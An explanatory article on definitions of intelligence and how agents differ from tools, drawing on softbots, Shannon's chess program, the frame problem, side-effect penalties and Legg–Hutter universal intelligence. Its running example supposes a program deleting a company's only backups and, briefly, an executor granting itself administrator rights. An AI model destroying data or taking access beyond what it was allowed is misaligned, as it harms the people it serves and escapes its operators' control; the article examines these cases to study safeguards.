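# Definitions of intelligence and the difference between agents and tools

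## What do "intelligence", "agent" and "tool" mean here?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that selects actions for their effect on a goal, and a tool is a system that performs a function for a user without pursuing a goal of its own. Both descriptions are rough, and researchers dispute what each requires. Definitions of intelligence bear on this dispute because some require both local reasoning, which means working out correct steps within a given task, and holistic evaluation, which means judging an action by all the effects it would have, including those nobody asked about. It is an open question whether a two-part definition like this, or any rival, can be used to distinguish agents from tools.

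Suppose an administrator types the command "free 100 GB on this server". The quickest way to obey is to delete one large folder that holds the only backups of the company's data. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined nearly the same accident. Their "softbot" (a software robot) was told to bring disk use below 90%, and did so by deleting irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. They concluded that some ways of carrying out an order are worse than others, and that sometimes it is better not to carry it out at all.

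Four programs could take the administrator's command, and a definition that separates agents from tools ought to be able to place each of them:

- The script lists the files by size and deletes from the top of the list until the sizes add up to 100 GB.
- The adviser searches through combinations of deletions, compressions and transfers for the cheapest plan that frees 100 GB. It prints the plan and stops.
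- The forecaster takes any deletion that someone proposes and predicts what it would cause, down to the failed restore next month. It recommends nothing.
- The executor runs the same search as the adviser, carries out the plan that scores best, and searches again whenever something blocks it, say a write-protected folder.

A policy is the rule, however implemented, that a system uses to turn what it has observed into an action. The script's policy fits on one line, while the executor's is the combination of its search, scoring and replanning. The environment is everything outside the system that provides its inputs and that its outputs can affect. For the script, this is mostly the file system. For the adviser, it includes the administrator, since a printed plan changes nothing on the disk until somebody reads it and acts.

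A goal is a standard that ranks outcomes and guides what a system does. "100 GB free" is a very coarse goal with two ranks (done, not done), and deleting the backups meets it as well as deleting any other 100 GB. A utility function is finer because it gives each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. Suppose the adviser and the executor both score a plan by U = F − t, where F is 1,000 if the plan frees at least 100 GB and 0 if it doesn't, and t is the time the work takes in minutes. Deleting the backups takes one minute and scores 999. Compressing old logs and moving finished projects to another disk takes three hours and scores 820, so deleting the backups ranks higher. If the function also subtracts 5,000 from any plan that destroys the only copy of something, deleting the backups scores −4,001 and the same search selects the slower plan, which still scores 820.

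The penalty works only if the program can tell which plans destroy an only copy. That depends on its world model, the internal representation it uses to predict the results of an action. If the model holds only file sizes and transfer speeds, the penalty will never be triggered. *Intelligent agent*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, sorts agents by which of these parts they have. A reflex agent applies fixed rules to what it currently perceives, a model-based agent also keeps a representation of its environment, a goal-based agent picks actions that lead towards a goal, and a utility-based agent picks actions that maximise a utility function. The script is close to the reflex type and the executor to the utility-based type. The forecaster doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it has a rich model but doesn't choose actions.

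"Intelligence" is also ambiguous. Bruiger (2021) points out in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that many definitions leave it unclear whether the word refers to observed behaviour or to an inner capacity behind it. The choice affects how the adviser and the executor compare. They run the same search, so they are equally intelligent if intelligence is the capacity to find good plans, but if it is success in changing the world, the adviser has none until a person acts on its plan.

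### Three senses of "understanding wider effects"

People who say that the script "doesn't understand what it's doing" could mean that it fails to predict the effects of its actions, to weigh them, or to share our values. A program can do one of these without the others.

Predicting means foreseeing the wider effects, which the forecaster does and the script doesn't. Weighing means taking those effects into account when choosing. If an executor uses the forecaster's world model but still scores plans by U = F − t, it will predict the loss of the backups in full detail and delete them anyway, because nothing in its score depends on them. Sharing values means weighing the effects as the people affected would. The penalty of 5,000 was somebody's guess, which is far too high for a server that will be scrapped tomorrow and may be far too low for one in a hospital.

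Weld and Etzioni's remedy for their softbot lets it do some of the predicting and weighing. A person can give the planning program constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a sentence in logic. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies the constraint if every instance of C that holds in W₀ also holds in every Wⱼ. The program doesn't have to fix violations that already exist at the start. In the disk example, C reads "f is on tape, or f is a file", for any f. Deleting an unarchived paper would make both halves false, so the planner has to archive the paper first or free the space another way. If it can do neither, it must refuse the order, since these constraints override direct commands.

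So an effect counts even if the order never mentioned it. But it counts only because a person thought of tape in advance, and nothing stops a harm that no constraint covers. The predictions are also perfect by assumption. In this setting, the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a fixed, known result. None of this is true of a real server. Weld and Etzioni also considered a utility function but preferred constraints, because searching for the best plan can, in the worst case, force a program to go through every possible plan. They considered building safe reflexes into the agent by hand as well, and remarked that users with different notions of harm would each need a re-engineered agent. Their constraints don't solve this problem of sharing values either, since somebody still has to write them for each user.

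### Where the evaluation sits

Someone or something has to decide whether the backups may be deleted. The machine, its user or its designer can make this evaluation, and a 1943 paper on machines and animals, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, has an example of each. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote it to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

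Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move towards a final condition. A gun may serve its user's purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so the goal is not intrinsic to the gun. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has an intrinsic goal, because signals from the target correct its course according to how far it is off target. This is negative feedback, and they held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it.

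The script resembles the clock because its designer decided in advance that large files are expendable, and no further evaluation takes place. The forecaster resembles the gun because its effects depend on what the user does with it. The executor resembles the torpedo. The adviser doesn't fit neatly with any of the three, because the machine ranks the plans but the user, if paying attention, decides whether the top one is acceptable.

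A small change would make the script purposeful by the 1943 standard, though. If it read the free space after each deletion and stopped at 100 GB, the remaining gap would control its behaviour, just as the distance from the target controls the torpedo's. The script would still have no more information about backups than before. Negative feedback is evidence that a machine is steering towards something, but not evidence of whether it takes account of the damage it does on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues also conceded that the vagueness of "may interpret" left their definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they found it useful.

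### Agents and mere programs

By the mid-1990s "agent" was a fashionable word in software, and two papers tried to pin it down. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses people who work on AI. They worried that the word might turn into a "noise" term. Their weak notion of agency asks for four properties:

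- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, possibly human ones, through some kind of communication language
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does more than respond

The executor has autonomy and reactivity. Whether it has pro-activeness depends on how much initiative one expects from a program that waits for a command, and a command prompt is a poor sort of conversation. None of the four properties concerns the backups. A stronger notion, common among AI researchers of the time, adds that people describe or build the system in terms of mental states such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings saw the trouble with this, which is that almost anything fits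 such a description. They quote Yoav Shoham, another AI researcher, on the light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is coherent, and useless, because we already have a simpler mechanical account of the switch. (Later researchers have tried to turn that intuition into formal tests of agency.)

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, started from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They noted that every program is an agent under this definition if input counts as sensing and output as acting. They defined an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda",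 and thereby affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output doesn't normally change its later input and because it runs once, then stops until it is called again. A spell checker run on a finished document typically doesn't qualify for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as someone types might. A thermostat does qualify, and Franklin and Graesser accepted that consequence of their definition.

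The original script fails in the same way as the payroll program. The executor passes, at least while the job lasts, because each deletion changes what it finds next. Sumpy, one of Franklin and Graesser's own examples, is similar to the executor. It moves through a Unix file system, compressing files and backing them up, and sleeps when the machine is busy.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends largely on what "its own agenda" means. Franklin and Graesser let a goal count as the system's own even if a designer put it there. Bruiger is much stricter. He holds that an agent acts on its own behalf, as an organism does in keeping itself alive, while a tool shows only the derived intelligence of its designer or user, and he considers the difference categorical. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that the goals of present AI agents come mostly from the people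 operating them, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. Such a car is a tool by Bruiger's standard and an agent by Franklin and Graesser's, even if both sides agree on all the facts about it. "A goal of its own" can mean a goal that originates in the system or one that operates in it, and much of the dispute over agents and tools comes from switching between these meanings.

Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, and they prefer not to draw a line between agents and non-agents. The seven capacities are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps the room and checks for dust ranks low on this profile but has some claim to be called an agent. Systems that only predict or classify, such as programs that work out protein structures,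 aren't usually called agents, and that usage would exclude the forecaster.

### The engineering sense of "agent", and "tool use"

Software engineers now use "agent" in a quite specific sense. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt. In a longer passage that the website Conffab reprints under the same title, Willison explains that the model outputs a request for an action, the software around it (the harness) executes the request, and the result goes back into the model. This repeats until the loop meets a stopping condition.

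In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes the same step as a move from a stateless model, which maps prompts to responses, to a system that persists and acts. In his words, "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". He thinks the system is new because it generates its course of action at run time, whereas older automation followed a policy that a developer had fixed beforehand. He grants that the model is itself a fixed function while it runs, so the novelty is the range of plans it can produce without anyone having listed them or modelled the task.

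Usage still varies. Less than three weeks after his post, Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI's press material called an agent a "system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare a similar OpenAI definition with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use, and they conclude that the term has no standard definition. The older contrast between tools and agents was about initiative. Willison also quotes Steve Jobs, who in 1984 called the computers of the day tools, "responders" that do what one asks, and expected the next stage to be agents that anticipate what one wants. By that standard, an LLM in a loop that waits for instructions is still something of a responder, although it meets Willison's definition of an agent.

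"Tool" has a second meaning in this engineering talk. Lassiter and Bent use it for a function that an agent can call to get information from an outside source or send information to it. In that sense, the server's delete command and the command that lists a folder are both tools. Calling such functions is known as "tool use", and it doesn't make a system a tool in the other sense, something with no goal of its own. In Willison's definition, calling tools in a loop is actually part of what makes a system an agent. If the adviser is built from a language model that lists folder after folder until it has found the cheapest plan, engineers would call it an agent because it runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, even though it never deletes a file. The same program would be a tool under the proposal known as tool AI, which is to build advanced AI that informs or advises people and does not act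 by itself.

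## What does it mean to define intelligence as local reasoning plus holistic evaluation?

This two-part definition counts a system as intelligent only if it can work out correct steps within a task and judge an action by all its consequences. The script from the disk example has a little of the first ability, because it adds up file sizes correctly, but none of the second. No standard text states the definition in these words. Several known definitions share its form, some only loosely, and they describe evaluation quite differently.

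### Judgement, "global capacity" and consequences

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, the French psychologist Alfred Binet (1905) described tests to identify schoolchildren who needed special classes. He named judging, comprehending and reasoning well as the essential activities of intelligence, but he put judgement first, also calling it good sense or practical sense. Part of his evidence was a girl he was observing, whose memory he had measured as much better than his own, though she was a classic case of what doctors then called imbecility. He therefore designed his tests to tempt children into absurd answers. Ordinary mistakes mattered less to him than absurd ones, which he took as proof that a child lacked judgement.

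Binet later described intelligent thought in terms of direction, adaptation and criticism. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, explain criticism as the power to evaluate and control one's own behaviour. One task on his scale illustrates this. A child has to put the two halves of a divided rectangle back together, which involves keeping the figure in mind, trying out arrangements and comparing each one with a model. The comparison is a kind of evaluation, but it is hardly holistic, because it covers only one figure and the examiner supplied the model. Binet's remarks about good sense cover much more than this task does.

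The psychologist David Wechsler defined intelligence as a person's "global capacity" to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with the environment. Thinking rationally covers local reasoning, and dealing effectively with an environment for long requires some regard for consequences. But "global" describes a capacity that belongs to the person as a whole, and doesn't mean that the person considers effects on everyone else. Someone who has forged cheques for twenty years without getting caught can therefore meet this definition. A tool with no goal of its own can't, however well it reasons, because the definition requires purposeful action.

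In their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*) are more explicit about consequences. They hold that an agent acts intelligently to the degree that its actions suit its circumstances, its goals and its limits of perception and computation, and that it takes into account what those actions lead to, both soon and much later, "including the effects on society and the environment". They also include learning from experience and flexibility when environments or goals change. Their definition is close to the two-part form, but "takes into account" is a weak requirement, because an executor that foresees the loss of the backups, subtracts one point for it and deletes them anyway has, strictly speaking, met it.

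Poole and Mackworth also judge an agent solely by how it acts, and they consider agents equally good if they have the same effect in the world. They count giving advice as an action, and their list of agents includes thermostats and airplanes. If the administrator carries out every plan that the adviser prints, the adviser and the executor have the same effect on the server and are equally good agents. This view makes it hard to treat tools as a separate category, since an airplane is clearly a tool.

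Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, proposes a slightly different kind of two-part definition. Chen reviews six existing definitions and thinks the ones based on prediction explain a lot, but not how a prediction leads to behaviour or to any benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The forecaster can predict, but it is doubtful that it can benefit, because nothing that happens to the server is good or bad for the forecaster.

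People who study intelligence have not reached a consensus on any of this. Urbina and Dillon describe two surveys of expert definitions, one of fourteen researchers in 1921 and one of twenty-four in 1986. The editors of the later survey used fifty-five categories or combinations of categories to classify the twenty-four answers. In 1921 Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, a definition that omits the backups.

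It may also be a mistake to ask which definition is true. Chen adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that a definition of a vague everyday concept can only be more or less satisfactory, and his four criteria for comparing candidates: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The two-part definition does fairly well on similarity, because most people would call it stupid to delete a company's only backups to save some time. It does badly on exactness, because "everything an action would bring about" is no more exact than "broad" and "deep", the kind of words Chen warns against relying on in definitions.

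### A version that a machine can run

Chess has an exact version of the two-part form. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) designed a chess program that he had not yet run on a machine. One group of its routines handles the rules. These routines make a move on the stored board, list the moves open to each type of piece, and collect all the legal moves in a position. With them alone, a machine can play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and could generally checkmate it in four or five moves.

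A further routine scores the position. It counts certain features for each side and adds up the weighted differences:

f = Σ w × (White's count − Black's count)

The weight w is 200 for the king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. Each legal move open to a side adds 0.1, and each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5. Shannon thought a serious version would need many other terms, such as the safety of the king.

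A master routine connects the moves with the scores using a procedure called minimax. For each White move, it finds Black's reply with the lowest score, assuming that Black will play it. It then chooses the White move for which this lowest score is highest.

Suppose White has two candidate moves in a level position. The first captures a pawn with the queen, which scores +1 immediately after the capture. But Black can reply by taking the queen, which lowers the score by 9, so the move is worth 1 − 9 = −8. The second is a quiet move that, after Black's best reply, leaves White with three more legal moves than Black. Each extra move counts for 0.1, so the quiet move is worth +0.3. A program that scores the board right after its own move takes the pawn, because 1 is more than 0.3. A program that uses minimax compares −8 with +0.3 and plays the quiet move.

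Both programs have the correct rules and use the same formula, but they differ in how many of a move's consequences they include in the score. This is a fair small-scale model of what people mean when they call a system clever about a task but stupid about its effects. Stopping at a bad moment can also spoil the evaluation. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula credits White with nine points that will be gone a move later. Shannon therefore wanted to apply the formula only in quiet positions, with no exchange under way.

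The formula is also needed because calculating every variation to the end of the game would take too long. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. Shannon estimated that a machine calculating one variation per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to calculate its first move in full. The search has to stop somewhere, and the formula then gives a rough idea, based on the whole board, of who is better off in the long run.

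So the evaluation is holistic only within chess. The program stores a position as 64 numbers between −6 and +6, plus a few more for things like whose turn it is. It can't evaluate effects that these numbers can't express, so the score stays the same even if the opponent is a six-year-old who is about to give up chess for good.

The standard for evaluating positions in Shannon's chess program also came from a person. Shannon called the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 his "rough estimate". He gave the king a value of 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else, and he noted that changing the coefficients easily changes the machine's style of play. He also considered a higher-level program that would adjust them based on the results of past games, but a person would still have to set winning as that program's goal. Later programs such as AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against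 themselves, but people still supplied the definition of winning.

### Knowing which effects to look at

To look just three moves ahead for each side, Shannon's simpler design has to score about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at a very optimistic speed. He compared this with an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. In one position, a master considered sixteen variations, with 44 positions in total. To narrow the search, Shannon proposed a function that rates whether a move is worth exploring, with high values for checks, captures and attacks. He added that it must not reject moves that merely look bad, because a move that puts a piece in danger is often very strong.

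Somebody who knows chess can write such a function, but nobody has a comparable list of forceful moves for the world outside chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about what goes wrong. A robot called R1, whose only task is to fend for itself, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key, and works out that the battery is on a wagon and that the action PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t) will remove it from the room. R1 acts at once and gets the battery out before the explosion, but the bomb is on the same wagon. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that pulling out the wagon will also bring out the bomb.

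R1's failure is different from the script's because R1 has all the facts it needs but doesn't put two of them together, while the script has no information about backups. So the designers build a robot that works out the implications of its actions, including side effects. According to *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, there are so many implications that the robot is still working through them when the bomb explodes. One of them is that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A later model has instructions to ignore irrelevant implications, but it first identifies them one by one, and it is still doing so when its bomb explodes.

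The last robot could skip the irrelevant implications without looking at them, as people surely do, only if something sorted the relevant from the irrelevant with less work than examining each item. The story leaves open what that could be.

Dennett's robots illustrate what philosophers call the frame problem, a name that originally referred to a narrower problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described that problem in 1969 for a logical notation that let a program reason about actions. The notation needs a statement for each change. In the example used in Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it. Ordinary logic doesn't let the program conclude from this that pressing the switch leaves the owner the same, or that selling the lamp doesn't turn it off, so each of these facts needs its own statement. With 100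 actions and 100 properties there are 10,000 pairs, and if each action changes just one property, 9,900 of the statements are about what doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) describes the challenge as representing the effects of actions without having to list a large number of obvious non-effects.

Logicians have more or less solved this version, according to the current edition of the encyclopedia's *The Frame Problem*. The usual approach is a default rule that everything stays as it was unless there is a reason to think it changed. This rule wouldn't have saved R1, because the robot would still have assumed the bomb stayed in the room unless it recognized the wagon's movement as a reason to think otherwise.

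In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor raised the broader problem of how a robot's program decides which beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot has started on a course of action. Fodor distinguished specialised mental systems, such as those for vision, from central cognition, which settles what to believe and what to do. A specialised system draws on a limited store of information, which is why an optical illusion can make two lines look unequal even to a viewer who knows they are the same length. Central cognition has no such limit, and Fodor argued that two of its properties make it hard to mechanise.

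Any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, a property Fodor called isotropy. An administrator who is about to delete backups to free disk space might remember that a former employee is suing the company and that a court could ask for old emails, although lawsuits have no obvious connection to disk space. The judgement also depends on the whole set of beliefs, a property Fodor called Quinean after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose a note on the server says that a second copy of the backups exists. How far to trust the note depends on how well it fits with everything else the administrator believes about the company. Holistic evaluation appears to need both properties. Fodor thought that cognitive science had made almost no progress on central cognition and might never make much.

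Not everyone accepts that the problem is this deep. Lormand regards the philosophers' versions as only superficially related to the original technical one, so a failure to solve them needn't count against the methods AI researchers developed for the original. Conscious Entities discusses a reply by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars. In their model of the mind, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to broadcast their results to all the others, so no central process has to check every belief for relevance. But each process still has to recognise when it has something to contribute, and the model includes no explanation of how a process about lawsuits would come to react to a question about disk space.

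Large language models learn from text which considerations tend to go together. A model asked about deleting a backup folder will often mention lawsuits, even though nobody wrote a rule linking the two. Dennett's robots couldn't do this, and it weakens any argument that machines can't pick out relevant effects at all. But it doesn't show that a model finds the effects that matter in a particular case, or that finding them changes what it does.

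### Two ways to make "wider effects" exact

Suppose the predictions are good enough. There is still the question of how to turn "everything the action would bring about" into something a program can compute. One answer is to give a value to complete outcomes, where an outcome includes everything that happens afterwards. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is its value, then the value of the action is

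V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

with the sum taken over all possible outcomes. In the disk example, deleting the backups scored 999 and the slower plan 820. Say there is a 5% chance that the main disk fails within the year, and that losing the data for good is worth −20,000. Deleting the backups now has the value 999 − 0.05 × 20,000 = −1, and the slower plan wins, assuming that it keeps the data safe. No special rule about only copies is necessary, because the harm enters through the outcomes in which it occurs. With a 0.5% chance of failure, the value is 999 − 100 = 899, and deleting the backups wins again.

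In principle, this leaves nothing out. Chess has an exact version, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but computing it could take 10⁹⁰ years. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores systems by their success across many environments, also assumes that each course of events has a score. The larger difficulty is defining the function U, which has to give a sensible number to every outcome, including those nobody thought of. If U omits the lawsuit, a program can predict it perfectly and still give it no weight.

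The other answer is to penalise a system for closing off possibilities, which avoids valuing outcomes one by one. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) proposed comparing the states a system can still reach after acting with those it could have reached had it done nothing. In a simplified version, each state is either reachable or not, and the penalty is the share of states lost.

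Suppose there are four states: a restored database after a crash, last month's records on an auditor's screen, a set of old installation files still on the disk, and a disk with 100 GB free. All four are within reach if the program does nothing. Deleting the backups puts the restored database and the old records out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The slower plan keeps all four within reach, so its penalty is 0. If the program subtracts the penalty times a weight β from the original score, deleting the backups scores 999 − 0.5β and the slower plan still scores 820. The slower plan wins if β is above 358.

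A person still has to choose the list of states and the weight β, even though this looks more neutral than a utility function because nobody had to say that databases are valuable. Those choices determine how much each deletion matters, as the penalty of 5,000 did before. Deleting the old installation files carries a penalty of 0.25, half the penalty for deleting the backups, even if nobody will ever want the files. Splitting "installation files" into fifty separate states would make them matter far more than the database.

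The choice of which state to compare against also matters. Weld and Etzioni's constraints compared each later state with the world at the start, which was harmless in their setting because only the agent changed anything. On a shared server, the same comparison gives the executor a reason to stop a colleague from deleting her own files. Comparing with a world in which the system never acted avoids this problem, but it can reward a system for undoing its own good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. They therefore made a new comparison at every step, against what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

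Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalised any gain or loss in how well the agent could achieve them. This rule would penalise an executor for giving itself administrator rights even if it destroyed nothing, because it could then achieve many more things. In small grid worlds, the method avoided a range of side effects even with random auxiliary goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried it in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and used a default course of action to filter out tasks that would have become impossible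 anyway.

These results come from simulated worlds, where a side effect is something like a broken vase or a disturbed pattern of cells. The developers of today's language models mostly train them instead on people's ratings of example answers or on written principles, so the standard comes from the raters and from whoever wrote the principles.

### An evaluation needs a standard

The forecaster can predict outcomes but has no standard for judging them. It describes the failed restore the same way it would describe a change in a file's date, and nothing in it makes one worse than the other. So by the two-part definition it lacks holistic evaluation, although it has the best world model of the four programs. A programmer could add a standard by having it print "bad" next to any deletion that destroys the only copy of a file. That standard would rank outcomes and guide what the forecaster prints,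 so it would already look like a goal.

This is a problem for distinguishing agents from tools by their intelligence. If every standard of this sort is a goal, any system that meets the two-part definition has a goal, and an intelligent tool is impossible by definition. Adding one word to the forecaster's output would turn it into an agent. If a system can have a standard without having a goal, intelligent tools are possible, but the definition no longer distinguishes them from agents. For instance, the adviser and the executor either both meet the definition or both fail it, whatever penalties the programmer adds.

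A better standard doesn't help with this either. Richard Loosemore has argued that a really intelligent system would notice when its standard leads to absurd results, but it would need a further standard to judge them absurd. How the system uses the standard might matter more. Shannon's scoring routine ranks chess positions but doesn't choose moves on its own. Once the master routine picks moves by those scores, the program appears to be trying to win, although the scoring formula hasn't changed.

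## Does defining intelligence as success at goals tell agents from tools?

A definition can also ignore what happens inside a system and rank the system by how well it reaches goals. This doesn't separate agents from tools very well, because the goals used for the ranking needn't be the system's own. The best-known definition of this kind is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which condenses what expert definitions of human intelligence have in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

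Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without having a goal. But nobody could observe that intelligence and it would make no practical difference, so their definition requires a goal. The agent must then learn what its goal is. Programming it in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words doesn't work even with a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, with each reward a number from 0 to 1, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns a reward, so a new environment can bring a new goal.

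### The formula

The universal intelligence of a policy is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the policy. For every history of actions, observations and rewards, it gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment. For every history, it gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
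- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, from the first step onwards and without an end date.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program length halves it.

Because V covers the whole future, a short-sighted agent gets a lower V. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Resting for the first two steps gives a reward of 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding gives 0 + 1/4, or 0.25. A program that only maximises its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves, and so gets a lower V.

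So the formula contains something like holistic evaluation, but the environment's rewards determine what counts. Deleting the backups lowers V if a restore fails next month and the server's rewards drop as a result, but it doesn't lower V if nothing in the environment ties rewards to the backups, however many people are upset.

The formula doesn't specify how the policy works. Legg and Hutter mention that π could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. They also consider the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. They would call such a machine intelligent, despite the table, if it did well in a huge range of environments. They give a similar reply to John Searle, who argued that a system can appear intelligent without understanding anything. For them, understanding matters only if it improves performance,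 in which case Υ already partly measures it. A high score therefore doesn't require local reasoning in the sense of working anything out, since a table of stored answers would be enough.

### Three servers

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how it works. On the junk server, all the large files are rubbish. On the backup server, the largest folder holds the only backups, and the reward comes only if a restore works next month. On the locked server, the largest files are write-protected, so the space has to come from somewhere else. Suppose the shortest programs that describe these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic easy.

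The script earns the full reward on the junk server and nothing on the others. A careful program checks what it is about to delete and looks for alternatives. It is slower and earns 0.6 on every server.

| Server | Weight | Weight if reversed | Script | Careful program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Backup | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Locked | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.5 (reversed: 0.125)** | **0.525 (reversed: 0.525)** |

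With the original weights, the careful program scores 0.525 and the script scores 0.5. If the weights are reversed, the script's score falls to 0.125 and the careful program's stays the same.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is like the script. It plays chess superbly but is useless in other environments, and chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that a very simple learner has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue. The learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one. It would lose every game of chess against Deep Blue, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

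Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so they needed a rule, and they chose Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average.

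An intelligent agent won't do well every time. In another example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time he shoots anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. The measure therefore averages success over many environments instead of treating success in a single one as intelligence.

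### Who chooses the weights?

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice of machine can therefore change a ranking. Theorists usually regard it as harmless because any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, which adds at most a fixed number of bits. The reversed weights in the table correspond to a machine on which the shortest program is 3 bits long for the junk server and 1 bit long for the locked server. The script loses three quarters of its score on this machine, although no program length changes by more than two bits.

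Legg and Hutter knew that the relative intelligence of agents could depend on the choice of reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. In their example, an agent's first action leads either to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever, or to hell, where it is 0 forever. They rescale rewards so that heaven is worth 1 in total. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every policy that starts with the right action scores more than 0.999 and every other policy scores less than 0.001, whatever it does afterwards.

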